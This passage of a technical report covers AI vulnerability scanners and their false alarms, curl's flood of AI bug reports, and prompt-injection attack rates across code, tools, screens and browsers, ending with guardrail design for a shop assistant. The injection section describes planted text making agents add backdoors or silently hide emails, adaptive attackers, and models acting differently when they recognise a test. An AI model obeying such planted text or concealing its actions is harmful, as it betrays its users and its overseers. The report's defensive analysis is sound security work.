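Li and colleagues then ran the tools on about 25 million lines of code from 24 active open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of Linux and the text editor Vim. They took up to 300 warnings from each tool on each project, 6,442 in all, and had Codex judge whether each was real. People rechecked 621 of these judgements and agreed with 94% of them.

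Of the 6,442 warnings, 5,896 (92%) were false. About 20% of Codex's 44 warnings were false, compared with 79% of Claude Code's 131 and 85% of the 829 CodeQL warnings examined. INFERROI had found two-thirds of the known flaws it was designed for, but 96% of its 352 examined warnings were false.

Codex partly assessed its own warnings, but the researchers rechecked up to five real and five false warnings for each tool and project, which would have covered most of Codex's 44. A more serious limit is that nobody knows how many flaws Codex missed. Its largest run took in about 6 million tokens, and the largest project, Keycloak, has slightly more than 6 million lines, so Codex can't have read all of it.

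Codex cost an average of $5.38 per project and Claude Code $9.67, and both took about 15 minutes. Claude Code cost less per warning, at $1.77 compared with $2.93, but the published figures work out to about $8.30 per real warning for Claude Code and $3.70 for Codex. RepoAudit, a research system run with the older model its developers had used, cost an average of $173 per project and once reached $1,248. LLMDFA, another research system run with its original model, took an average of 33 hours per project. Semgrep took less than a minute and had no model fees.

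Checking the warnings can cost more than producing them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

### How safe code comes to look dangerous

Four causes account for 94% of the false alarms that Li and colleagues classified. The code below is simplified.

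The largest group, 63%, came from tools that misjudged what a line does.

```java
String note = request.getParameter("note");
labels.put("gift note", note);
```

The visitor controls the text in `note`, so a scanner has good reason to track it. But `put` only stores the text in memory. IRIS treated this operation as a dangerous destination, which produced many false alarms. IRIS with the older GPT-4 contributed 1,640 of the 3,734 cases in this group, so the 63% partly reflects one noisy system. The share for Claude Code was 42%.

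Another 15% arose because the tool didn't follow the code into other functions or files.

```python
# orders.py
def cancel(order_id):
    db.delete(order_id)

# website.py
def cancel_request(user, order_id):
    if db.owner(order_id) == user.id:
        cancel(order_id)
```

A model that sees only `orders.py` may report that anyone can cancel any order. That report is wrong if every request has to go through `website.py`. In one case from the study, Claude Code warned that a function could stop without releasing some memory, but the function that called it released the memory during error handling.

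In 9% of cases, the tool overlooked a check or other safeguard along the path it was examining.

```c
order = find_order(id);
if (order == NULL)
    return NOT_FOUND;
/* many lines later */
print_label(order->address);
```

If the order doesn't exist, the check near the top makes the function return before it reaches the last line, which could otherwise crash the program.

The remaining 7% involved sequences of steps that can't happen. Vim has two functions with the same name that remove a scrollbar, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system.

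```c
destroy_scrollbar(left);    /* Haiku version? */
destroy_scrollbar(right);   /* Windows version? */
```

A model analysed two consecutive calls in Vim as if the first used the Haiku version of a function and the second the Windows version, but any working copy of Vim contains only one version.

These shares are approximate. Codex assigned the causes, and people agreed with 88% of the labels they checked. Some alarms had several causes, and Codex didn't choose the main one consistently.

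### Flaws that scanners miss

A tool can also be too ready to believe that code is safe. Claude Code missed a flaw in the image program ImageMagick that resembled this:

```c
pixels = allocate(size);
if (!read_header(file))
    return 0;
/* many lines later */
release(pixels);
```

It accepted the code because the last line releases the memory, although the early `return` skips that line.

More often, a tool didn't recognise one of the project's own functions. Both agents missed a flaw in a file of more than 17,000 lines because they didn't recognise that `nlmsg_new` allocates memory. They generally missed more flaws in large files. Li and colleagues then gave four tools a list of each project's own functions for allocating and releasing memory and repeated the test on 50 flaws.

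| Tool | Found without the list | Found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 40 | 48 |
| Codex | 34 | 45 |
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit | 0 | 24 |

A development team can write such a list once and reuse it, though someone has to keep it up to date.

Researchers often use traditional analysers to assess whether AI-written code is secure, but missed flaws make the results unreliable. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had people check 1,080 samples written by GPT-4o, each for one particular weakness, and these reviewers judged 39% vulnerable. CodeQL found only 34% of the vulnerable samples and Semgrep 54%. CodeQL classified 61% of all samples correctly, the same accuracy as labelling every sample secure.

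Two-thirds of CodeQL's alarms on these samples were correct, compared with 15% on the live projects. The tasks differed, but much of the gap is probably because vulnerable code was far more common among the samples. Counting only alarms that both tools agreed on raised precision to 76% and lowered recall to 30%.

### Two coding agents in 2025

The company that makes Semgrep published an earlier test of coding agents, *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, in September 2025. Its researchers ran older versions of the two agents on 11 open-source Python web applications and checked all 445 findings by hand. Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities and Codex found 21, but 86% of Claude Code's findings and 82% of Codex's were wrong. Semgrep calls these percentages false positive rates, but they are the share of alarms that were wrong, while the 5% in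 the example above is the share of safe code that was flagged.

The instructions may have made the results worse. They told each agent that somebody had already reported several vulnerabilities of a particular kind and asked it to find them all. An agent that found nothing would have had to contradict its user.

Claude Code did best on missing permission checks, which can let one customer open another's order. Of its 59 findings of this kind, 13 were real, while only 2 of its 38 SQL injection findings were. Finding SQL injection requires following a visitor's text through many functions to the database, which both agents did badly.

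Repeated runs also gave different results. Three runs of an agent with the same instructions on the same application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep thinks details get lost when an agent summarises its earlier work to make room for more code. Running the scan several times can uncover more flaws but also adds false alarms. Developers shouldn't assume a flaw has been fixed just because it's missing from the latest scan. Some tracking software treats a missing flaw as fixed, then opens a second ticket when a later scan finds it again.

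Comparing these results with those of the 2026 study is risky because the programs and kinds of flaw were different. Codex's share of false alarms was much lower in 2026, but Claude Code's fell only from 86% to 79%. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both tests.

### Using a model to filter warnings

A model can also check another tool's warnings instead of searching for flaws itself. ZeroFalse does this for CodeQL in three steps:

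1. It collects the code along the path that CodeQL considers dangerous, including code in other functions.
2. It adds 10 to 20 rules about that kind of vulnerability, such as which operations look like safety checks but aren't.
3. A language model decides whether the warning is real and gives its answer in a fixed format.

One false alarm from CodeQL shows why this can help. The visitor's text is in `param`, and the program later puts `bar` into a database command.

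```java
list.add("safe");
list.add(param);
list.add("moresafe");
list.remove(0);
bar = list.get(1);
```

CodeQL tracks the visitor's text into the list and warns of SQL injection. But after the program removes the first item, item 1 (counting from 0) is always "moresafe". A model that works through the code line by line can detect this.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested ten models on 58 CodeQL warnings from seven real projects. Of the 58 warnings, 35 were false and 23 were real. The counts below are calculated from their published scores.

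| Model | False alarms removed, of 35 | Real problems removed, of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

With GPT-5, a developer would have had to read 26 warnings instead of 58, and 23 of those 26 would have been real. The extra context in ZeroFalse's full instructions raised GPT-5's F1 score to 0.955, from 0.621 with only the warning and a few nearby lines.

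The sample is small, however, so even if a filter removes none of 23 real problems, its true error rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. Two projects supplied 29 of the 35 false alarms, and neither had any real problems. A filter also can't recover flaws that the first tool missed, and CodeQL missed 86% of the known flaws in Li and colleagues' test.

### Misleading names and comments

Names and comments help a model understand code, but the computer ignores comments, and a name doesn't guarantee what a function does. In one false alarm from the 2026 study, a model took a variable called `new` for newly allocated memory, which is what the word means in C++. A comment can also become out of date:

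```python
# The caller has already checked who owns the order
def cancel(order_id):
    db.delete(order_id)
```

The comment may have been true when somebody wrote it. If another programmer later adds a second route to `cancel` without a check, a model that relies on the comment will miss the flaw. An attacker could also write a false comment, or plant an instruction for the model in the code.

Comments, variable names and file names that reveal the flaw can also inflate test scores, and Semgrep points out that practice applications often contain them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 0.910 when it filtered warnings from a standard set of artificial Java programs, but 0.372 on the real projects. Iranmanesh and colleagues think such clues partly explain the drop.

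A developer can test for this by removing the comments, giving the functions neutral names and running the scan again. If the verdict changes, someone should check whether the original comments and names were accurate. Removing all comments permanently would be a mistake, since many contain correct information that the model can't get elsewhere.

### Reports to the curl project

Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, shows how quickly AI vulnerability reports have changed. Its maintainers used to receive reports that were entirely made up. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, dissected one in a talk. It described a crash in a function that didn't exist and included an invented debugging session as evidence. Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026, but Brockmeier (2026) reported in *Open source security in spite of AI* that by then Stenberg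 had also seen AI tools find flaws that other tools had missed.

Stenberg said made-up reports had practically disappeared by spring. Newer reports were usually correct, but there were far more of them. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg said the project was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. During one week in October, it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter, *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

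On November 5, the maintainers received 45 reports at once from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service they had asked to check their code. Each report came with a reproducer, a piece of code or input meant to trigger the problem. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the maintainers' initial verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
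| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) correctly identified a defect in the code, but only 11% correctly identified a vulnerability. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so the second figure might have been somewhat higher a few months earlier. The completely wrong report recommended replacing safe code with a version that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

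curl also shows how little an empty report proves. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, describes what happened next. Within a day, the company AISLE's own scanner had produced 29 reports, and six led to CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. AISLE sells this scanner and has every reason to publicise the comparison. But Stenberg's post came first, and OSS-Scanner's five confirmed flaws in November suggest that AISLE hadn't found everything either.

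### What counts as confirmation

According to Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026), it is now easy to search many parts of a program for possible flaws at once, and the slow part is checking and fixing them. Developers can check possible flaws with tests, reproductions, proofs and human review, but each method leaves some unconfirmed.

A test runs the program and compares the result with the right one. To check for the cancellation flaw, a tester can sign in as one customer and try to cancel another's order. If the cancellation goes through, the flaw is real, and the developers can keep the test to catch the flaw if it returns. But somebody has to know the right result. A test based on curl's completely wrong report would presumably have failed on the safe code and passed after the harmful change. Tests can also miss flaws that depend on rare timing, such as two cancellations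 that arrive at almost the same moment.

A working reproduction goes further by showing the problem happen. Running one would have shown within minutes that the curl crash was made up. But the reproduction has to start from a point an attacker can reach. A script that calls `cancel` directly will delete somebody else's order, but only because it skips the check in `website.py`. Many of the missing permission checks that coding agents reported in 2025 looked convincing until Semgrep's researchers tested them in the running application.

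Reproducing a defect doesn't confirm that it matters for security, as the 36 ordinary bugs in curl show. Testers also can't reproduce a flaw that appears only on hardware they don't have, or only after months of use. A system that reports only flaws it has reproduced will send fewer false alarms but leave out some real flaws. The shop could keep a separate list of serious suspected flaws that nobody has reproduced, for an expert to review.

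A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument in which a program has verified every step. It could show that `cancel_request` never deletes another customer's order, whatever input it receives, which no number of tests can do. But a proof covers only the rule someone wrote down. If the rule lets any employee cancel any order, the code can satisfy it and still let a warehouse worker cancel a neighbour's order. A proof about the source code may also not cover hardware faults. Failing to find a proof doesn't confirm a flaw, since the code may be correct but hard to prove.

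Related tools called solvers can check whether a suspicious path through the code is possible. LLMDFA can use one, yet all 25 of its warnings on live projects were false. In 20 of them, the model had misjudged what a line does, so the path wasn't dangerous even if it was possible. Li and colleagues suggest having a model propose limits on a program's values, then using formal methods to check whether the program can reach the flaw within those limits.

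Human triage, in which people decide which reports are real and how urgent they are, is the best way to judge whether a defect matters, but it is slow. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) describes a team of seven experienced maintainers who took from hours to several days to assess a report. People can't confirm every flaw by reading, especially one that depends on timing or on how a customer has set up the software. A long, confidently worded report can also mislead a tired reviewer.

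Since October 26, the curl project has asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of past submissions fell below the level the project treats as serious, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The project still handles serious flaws in private because attackers can read public reports, possibly before a fix is ready.

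## The same models attacked through code, tools, screens and browsers

A coding agent fixing a bug reads comments, settings and proposed changes that strangers may have written. It can also edit files and run commands, so indirect prompt injection can do as much damage here as in an inbox or a browser. Most tests cover a single channel and use their own models and attackers, so it is difficult to compare how hard the channels are to defend.

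Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives separate attack success rates for code, tools, screens and browsers. A system card describes a developer's tests of a new model. In the tool tests, the planted text arrives in results such as fetched emails. In the screen tests, the agent works from screenshots and controls a mouse and keyboard.

The September figures describe the previous release, since Anthropic announced the next version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the new version's system card, which again has a section on prompt injection.

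### Planting text where an agent will read it

Some of Anthropic's tests reuse attacks from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with tools, 15 with code and 8 with screens.

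In the code scenarios, the agent worked in a repository, the files and records that make up a software project. Participants could plant text only where an outsider might plausibly put it, such as a comment, a configuration file or the description of a proposed change. Many open-source projects invite proposals from anyone, so an attacker may not need to break into anything. If the attack worked, an agent asked to fix a bug might add a backdoor, a hidden way into the finished program.

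To attack agents with tools, participants planted text in fields such as a customer review or the body of an email. One attack made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. On screens, participants put the text in sidebars, advertisements and similar places.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. People usually read the reply, not the long log of what the agent did. The harmful action was also related to the agent's job, so a backdoor, for example, would appear among other code changes.

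Every model failed, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include attacks that participants chose not to submit for judging after seeing the agent's reply. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents are hijacked in ordinary use. But some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so a real attacker could develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

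### What each test of Fable 5.1 involved

Anthropic reports five tests, which differ in much more than the channel.

| Test | Scenarios | Source of the attacks | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37, covering code, tools and screens | 1,804 attacks from competitions | Results after 1, 10 and 15 |
| Shade, code | 40 | A program trained on the same scenarios | 200 |
| Stronger Shade, code | The same 40 | The program after longer training on more varied attacks | 200 |
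| Shade, screens | 14 | A program optimised on the same scenarios | 200 |
| Browser | 110 | Attacks developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 |

The benchmark and the browser test are static, meaning every model receives the same attacks. Static tests are easy to repeat but can't show how a model handles new attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the results of earlier attempts to improve later ones. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past defences whose previously reported attack success rate was zero.

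Gray Swan trained the code version of Shade, its adaptive attack program, against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones, including Fable 5.1. Training it on Fable 5.1 might have produced better attacks. But Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker couldn't do, and 200 attempts on one target would give the target's owner plenty of chances to notice.

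The guardrails differed too. Anthropic ran the Shade tests with and without an input filter on tool results, which it calls prompt injection probes. It ran the browser test without the filter, then with both the filter and an action gate. Gray Swan ran the benchmark without the filter. In all five tests, Anthropic left on its classifiers for dangerous requests about hacking and biology, and these mattered a great deal.

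### The weakest channel changes with the test

In the Gray Swan benchmark, Fable 5.1 was weakest on screens, where an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success, compared with 0.3% in code and 0.0% with tools. Shade, by contrast, succeeded more often in code (9.26% of attempts) than on screens (0.07%). The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts in code.

The benchmark figures cover 15 attempts and the Shade figures cover one, so the difference in code is larger than it looks. If the benchmark attempts were independent, 0.3% after 15 attempts would mean about 0.02% per attempt, or one in 5,000. The same model in the same channel almost never failed in the benchmark but failed more than half the time in the Shade test.

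The benchmark's ranking also rests on very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1 failed in five of 7,124 runs, so a few more failures in code could have changed the order. The screen test with Shade had two successful attacks in 2,800 attempts, in two of the 14 scenarios.

Other Anthropic models have different weak points. These figures are the share of attempts that succeeded when the model could reason before acting and the injection filter was off.

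| Model | Code, Shade | Code, stronger Shade | Screens, Shade | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

In the original Shade tests, Sonnet 5 looks more vulnerable to attacks through screens than through code, but code looks far weaker once the stronger attacker is included. Gray Swan hasn't reported a similarly strengthened attacker for screens in these results, so the gap may partly reflect how much work went into attacking each channel. A developer who read only the code and screen columns might put most of the protection in the wrong place.

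The most capable model does not always resist attacks best. Sonnet 5 is cheaper than Fable 5.1, yet it did better in the code and browser tests. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance.

Letting a model reason first often helped, but not in every case. On screens, the attack success rate against Opus 5 fell from 3.57% without reasoning to 0.18% with it. In code, the stronger attacker's success rate rose from 84.94% to 90.93% when the model reasoned first.

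### An older model behind the new one

Most of the successful code attacks counted against Fable 5.1 actually succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When one of Anthropic's classifiers flags a request as possibly seeking help with hacking, the product can pass it to Opus 4.8, which answers instead. In the original Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, presumably because planted instructions in code often resemble hacking. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those cases and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

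The stronger Shade test had the same pattern. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it, which works out to a success rate of roughly 89% for that model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests and followed no planted instructions. A classifier meant to prevent one kind of harm had therefore sent many attacks to a model that was more vulnerable to them.

Despite the zeros, Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the attacks that went to Opus 4.8, because the classifier determined which requests each model received and may have left Fable 5.1 with easier attacks. To settle this, Anthropic would have to test Fable 5.1 on the rerouted requests with the fallback turned off. The stronger Shade succeeded directly against both Fable 5 and Opus 5, so a model isn't safe just because it is newer than Opus 4.8.

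The fallback mattered less in other channels.

| Test | Share of requests answered by an older model | Successes through an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Shade | 95% | All |
| Code, stronger Shade | About 64% | All |
| Screens, Shade | 10% | 1 of 2 |
| Browser | 16% | 21 of 29 |
| Gray Swan benchmark | 23% | 1 of 5 |

In the browser test, 20 of the 29 successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, although it handled only 11% of the attempts. Testers had developed those attacks against its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.7, which may be why they worked so well. In the benchmark, the success rate was about the same whether the new model or an older one answered. Routing requests to an older model is not always harmful, but a developer has to test the combination.

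The fallback doesn't explain all the differences between Anthropic's reports either. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from the June system card, in which adaptive attacks in code succeeded in 0.41% of attempts against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. In September, the rate for Fable 5 was 9.70%, with Opus 4.8 answering 99% of the requests. If only the routing had changed, the new rate should have been close to 2%. Something else about the test must also have changed, such as the attacker's training.

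### Opus 4.6 in February

In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 against adaptive attackers in code, on screens and in browsers. No attack in code succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario. On screens, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of the screen scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Attacks through browsers succeeded even more often in results that Anthropic published in April. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of those results, gives a success rate against Opus 4.6 of 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them. A newer model, Mythos Preview, failed in only one of the 148 browser scenarios without safeguards, and the success rate of attacks on it through screens was 0.43%.

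The February results gave product teams reason to worry about screens but not code. By September, the original Shade tests of Fable 5.1 suggested the opposite. The models had improved on screens, but Anthropic had also begun to count answers from fallback models, and Gray Swan had built a stronger attacker for code.

The browser test had changed even more. In an earlier version, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, while the September test used fixed attacks and ten attempts. Some of the apparent improvement between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 could therefore come from an easier test, although Mythos Preview's large gain within the April results suggests that the models did get better.

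A benchmark can change while keeping its name. The Decoder reported in July that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September the figure was 4.8%, but by then the reported results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

### What ten more attempts are worth

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

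1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the browser test, p was 2.64% and k was 10, so the formula gives 23.4%. At that rate, the attacker would have broken about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but it broke 10. The formula overestimates in other tests too.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |
| Fable 5.1, code, Shade | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78% |
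| The same with the input filter | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The formula goes wrong because successes cluster. In the browser test, all 29 successes came from 10 scenarios, where about 29% of attempts succeeded. All 1,000 attempts in the other 100 scenarios failed, so the 2.64% average describes neither group. With a 29% chance per attempt, an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time.

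Because successful attacks cluster in a few weak scenarios, most users face less risk than the published average suggests, but a company whose use of the agent resembles one of those scenarios faces much more. A company can find out whether it is exposed in this way only by attacking its own set-up repeatedly, because one failed attack is weak evidence of safety. At a 29% success rate, a single attempt would fail 71% of the time.

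An attacker determined to compromise one company can keep trying, so the share of scenarios that eventually break is the better measure of that risk. The rate per attempt matters more when an attacker sends the same email to thousands of people.

### What filters and gates achieved

In code, the input filter stopped most successful attempts against Fable 5.1 without making many more scenarios safe from the stronger attacker.

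| Test and model | Success per attempt, before and after | Scenarios broken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Code, Shade, Fable 5.1 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Code, stronger Shade, Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Code, stronger Shade, Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 of 40 |
| Code, stronger Shade, Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 36 → 35 of 40 |
| Screens, Shade, Fable 5 | 2.50% → 1.93% | 6 → 5 of 14 |
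| Screens, Shade, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser, Fable 5.1, filter and gate | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |
| Browser, Fable 5, filter and gate | 6.04% → 0.09% | 18 → 1 of 110 |

Against the stronger Shade, the filter cut the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters, which is useful if the attacker has only one attempt. An attacker with 200 attempts could still break 36 of the 40 scenarios, so the filter provides very little protection in that case.

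The filter helped Sonnet 5 much less than Opus 5 in the same scenarios, possibly because the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 were also the ones the filter tended to miss. If so, a developer couldn't multiply the model's failure rate by the filter's to estimate how often an attack gets past both.

On screens, the filter made little difference to either Fable model. With Fable 5.1, it had only two successful attacks to prevent, so the result barely tests it. For Sonnet 5 without reasoning, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 4.86% to 1.04%, so filtering can help on screens too.

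The best results came from the browser test with auto mode, which adds an action gate to the filter. The gate is a classifier that blocks tool calls it labels dangerous. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, after a fallback to Opus 4.8.

This doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because Anthropic compared having both guardrails with having neither. The filter alone might have stopped most of these attacks. The unprotected version is also artificial, since the product in the test, Claude Cowork, always runs the filter. Comparing the filter with and without the gate would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to turn on auto mode.

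The result also doesn't show that browsers are now the safest channel, because the browser test used a fixed set of attacks and allowed ten attempts, while in the code test Shade had practised on the scenarios and had 200 attempts. Anthropic hasn't published a result for auto mode against the stronger Shade in this set of tests.

### Relying on a developer's own figures

In March 2026, VentureBeat compared Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and presented Anthropic as the only one that published prompt injection rates in this form, although all three used outside testers. Customers therefore have less evidence for judging whether an OpenAI or Google agent is weaker on screens or in code.

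Gray Swan's benchmark compares developers overall. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. But the test conditions weren't identical. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's dangerous-request classifiers on, and Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may include extra safeguards.

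Anthropic also reports the benchmark only for models that weren't targets in the competitions. This is partly fair, because participants tailor attacks to the models they target, which makes those models look worse. But it also means that a low score reflects attacks designed for other models. The competition, in which people attacked 13 models directly, is the harder test, and even there Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate.

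A company that tests its own product chooses the scenarios, the number of attempts and the guardrails. Anthropic itself also judged that all the successful browser attacks were in low-severity scenarios. Outside testers can catch some mistakes. Gray Swan found that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had let the models reason, and the September card corrects this.

Anthropic published results that make its products look bad, including the 56.87% rate and its own routing's contribution to it. These results are fairly convincing because the company had little reason to exaggerate them. A rate of zero deserves more caution. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes a test commissioned by Anthropic in which no attack succeeded across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. It then reports success rates of 60% to 80% for a targeted attack in a small number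 of trials. The 72 scenarios may not have included anything like that attack.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of the transcripts from a behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The audit didn't measure prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If recognising a test makes a model more suspicious of planted text, attacks will succeed more often against customers than in tests.

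## Choosing guardrails for a feature with several channels

A feature that combines channels can fail through any one of them, or because the inputs from two of them conflict. Suppose the shop gives its clerks an assistant that listens, follows the pointer and works in the browser. A clerk has an order open, points at the customer's delivery note and says "send this to Maria". The assistant has to decide what "this" refers to, find Maria's address and send the message from the clerk's webmail. The address book contains two Marias, one in the shop's warehouse and one at a lamp supplier.

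### From channels to guardrails

The clerk uses only voice and a pointer, but the assistant also reads the order page, the address book and the webmail page. These are the answers to the four questions from the start.

| Input | What is lost | What is ambiguous | Who else can write to it | Can the clerk see a mistake in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | The spelling of the name | Which Maria | Anyone near the microphone | If the screen shows the recipient |
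| Pointer | How much the clerk wants to include | The note, the order or the whole page | Whoever controls the page's layout | If the software outlines the selection |
| Order page | Anything outside the screenshot or without a label | Whether a sentence is information or an instruction | The customer who wrote the note | Not if the text is hidden |
| Address book | How the clerk knows each person | Two entries for Maria | Strangers, if the mail program saves senders automatically | If the screen shows the full address |
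| Webmail | Changes since the last screenshot | Similar buttons, such as "Reply" and "Reply all" | Anyone who emails the clerk | Only before the assistant clicks "Send" |

An email to the wrong Maria could give a customer's home address to another company, and the shop can't recall the email once it arrives. A message that fails to send usually wastes only a few minutes. A product team can start from the table below, but should replace the rows with its own failures and put the irreversible ones first.

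| What can go wrong | Harm | Guardrail | What the guardrail costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant picks the wrong Maria | Private data reaches an outsider | Code finds every match and shows a button for each | A tap when there are several matches |
| The selection is too large | The customer's address goes out with the note | Outline the selection and preview the exact text | A few seconds of reading |
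| Text on a page adds or changes a recipient | Theft of data | Accept only addresses from contacts the clerk has saved | The assistant can't write to an address on a page |
| The assistant clicks the wrong button in webmail | A reply to everyone, or a deleted message | Send through the mail service's programming interface | Works only with supported services |
| The software reads the pointer too late | The wrong order's note | Record the object under the pointer at the word "this" | Needs timestamps for each word |
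| A colleague or a video triggers the request | An unwanted message | Hold a key while speaking | No hands-free use |
| The assistant wrongly reports success | Maria never gets the note | Check the mail service's record | A short delay |
| A mistake gets past every check | Any of the above | Hold the message for 30 seconds with an undo button | Urgent messages arrive later |

A clerk who can't see the preview needs the assistant to read back the recipient's full name and company, because "Maria" alone could mean either of two people.

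### How small error rates add up

Suppose the assistant gets the speech right 95% of the time, the pointing 95% and the page 97%. If errors in the three are independent, the chance that all three are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.875

That is about 88%, so roughly 125 of every 1,000 requests contain at least one error. The calculation also leaves out the choice between the Marias. If one request in five names somebody with a namesake, and the assistant guesses wrong in half of those cases, the success rate falls to 79%. A recogniser that got 99% of requests right would raise that to 82%, but keeping the old recogniser and asking the clerk which Maria they mean would raise it to 88%.

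Independent errors are close to the worst case. The share of requests that fail would be 5% + 5% + 3% = 13% if no two errors fell on the same request, and only 5% if the errors overlapped as much as possible. A noisy, hectic shop might well cause speech and pointing errors on the same request, which would frustrate the clerk but spoil fewer requests overall.

A larger worry is that combining two channels can change how accurate each one is. In *IntenBot*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 people direct a virtual robot using speech, gaze and finger-pointing. When people spoke and pointed freely, the system did about as well as with full spoken commands, and they needed fewer words. After training to say as little as "Bring" while indicating an object, they got the right result on the first attempt less often. The researchers attribute this partly to worse transcription, because such short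 commands give the recogniser little context. A recogniser that is 95% accurate on full sentences may therefore be less accurate on a short command like "send this to Maria".

### When one channel corrects another

Channels can also correct each other's recognition errors, which researchers call mutual disambiguation. In an experimental map program called QuickSet, a user said "zoom out" and drew a checkmark with a pen. The speech recogniser ranked "zoom out" fourth among its guesses. The three guesses above it made sense only with a circle or a question mark, and the gesture recogniser had proposed neither, so the program rejected them and chose "zoom out".

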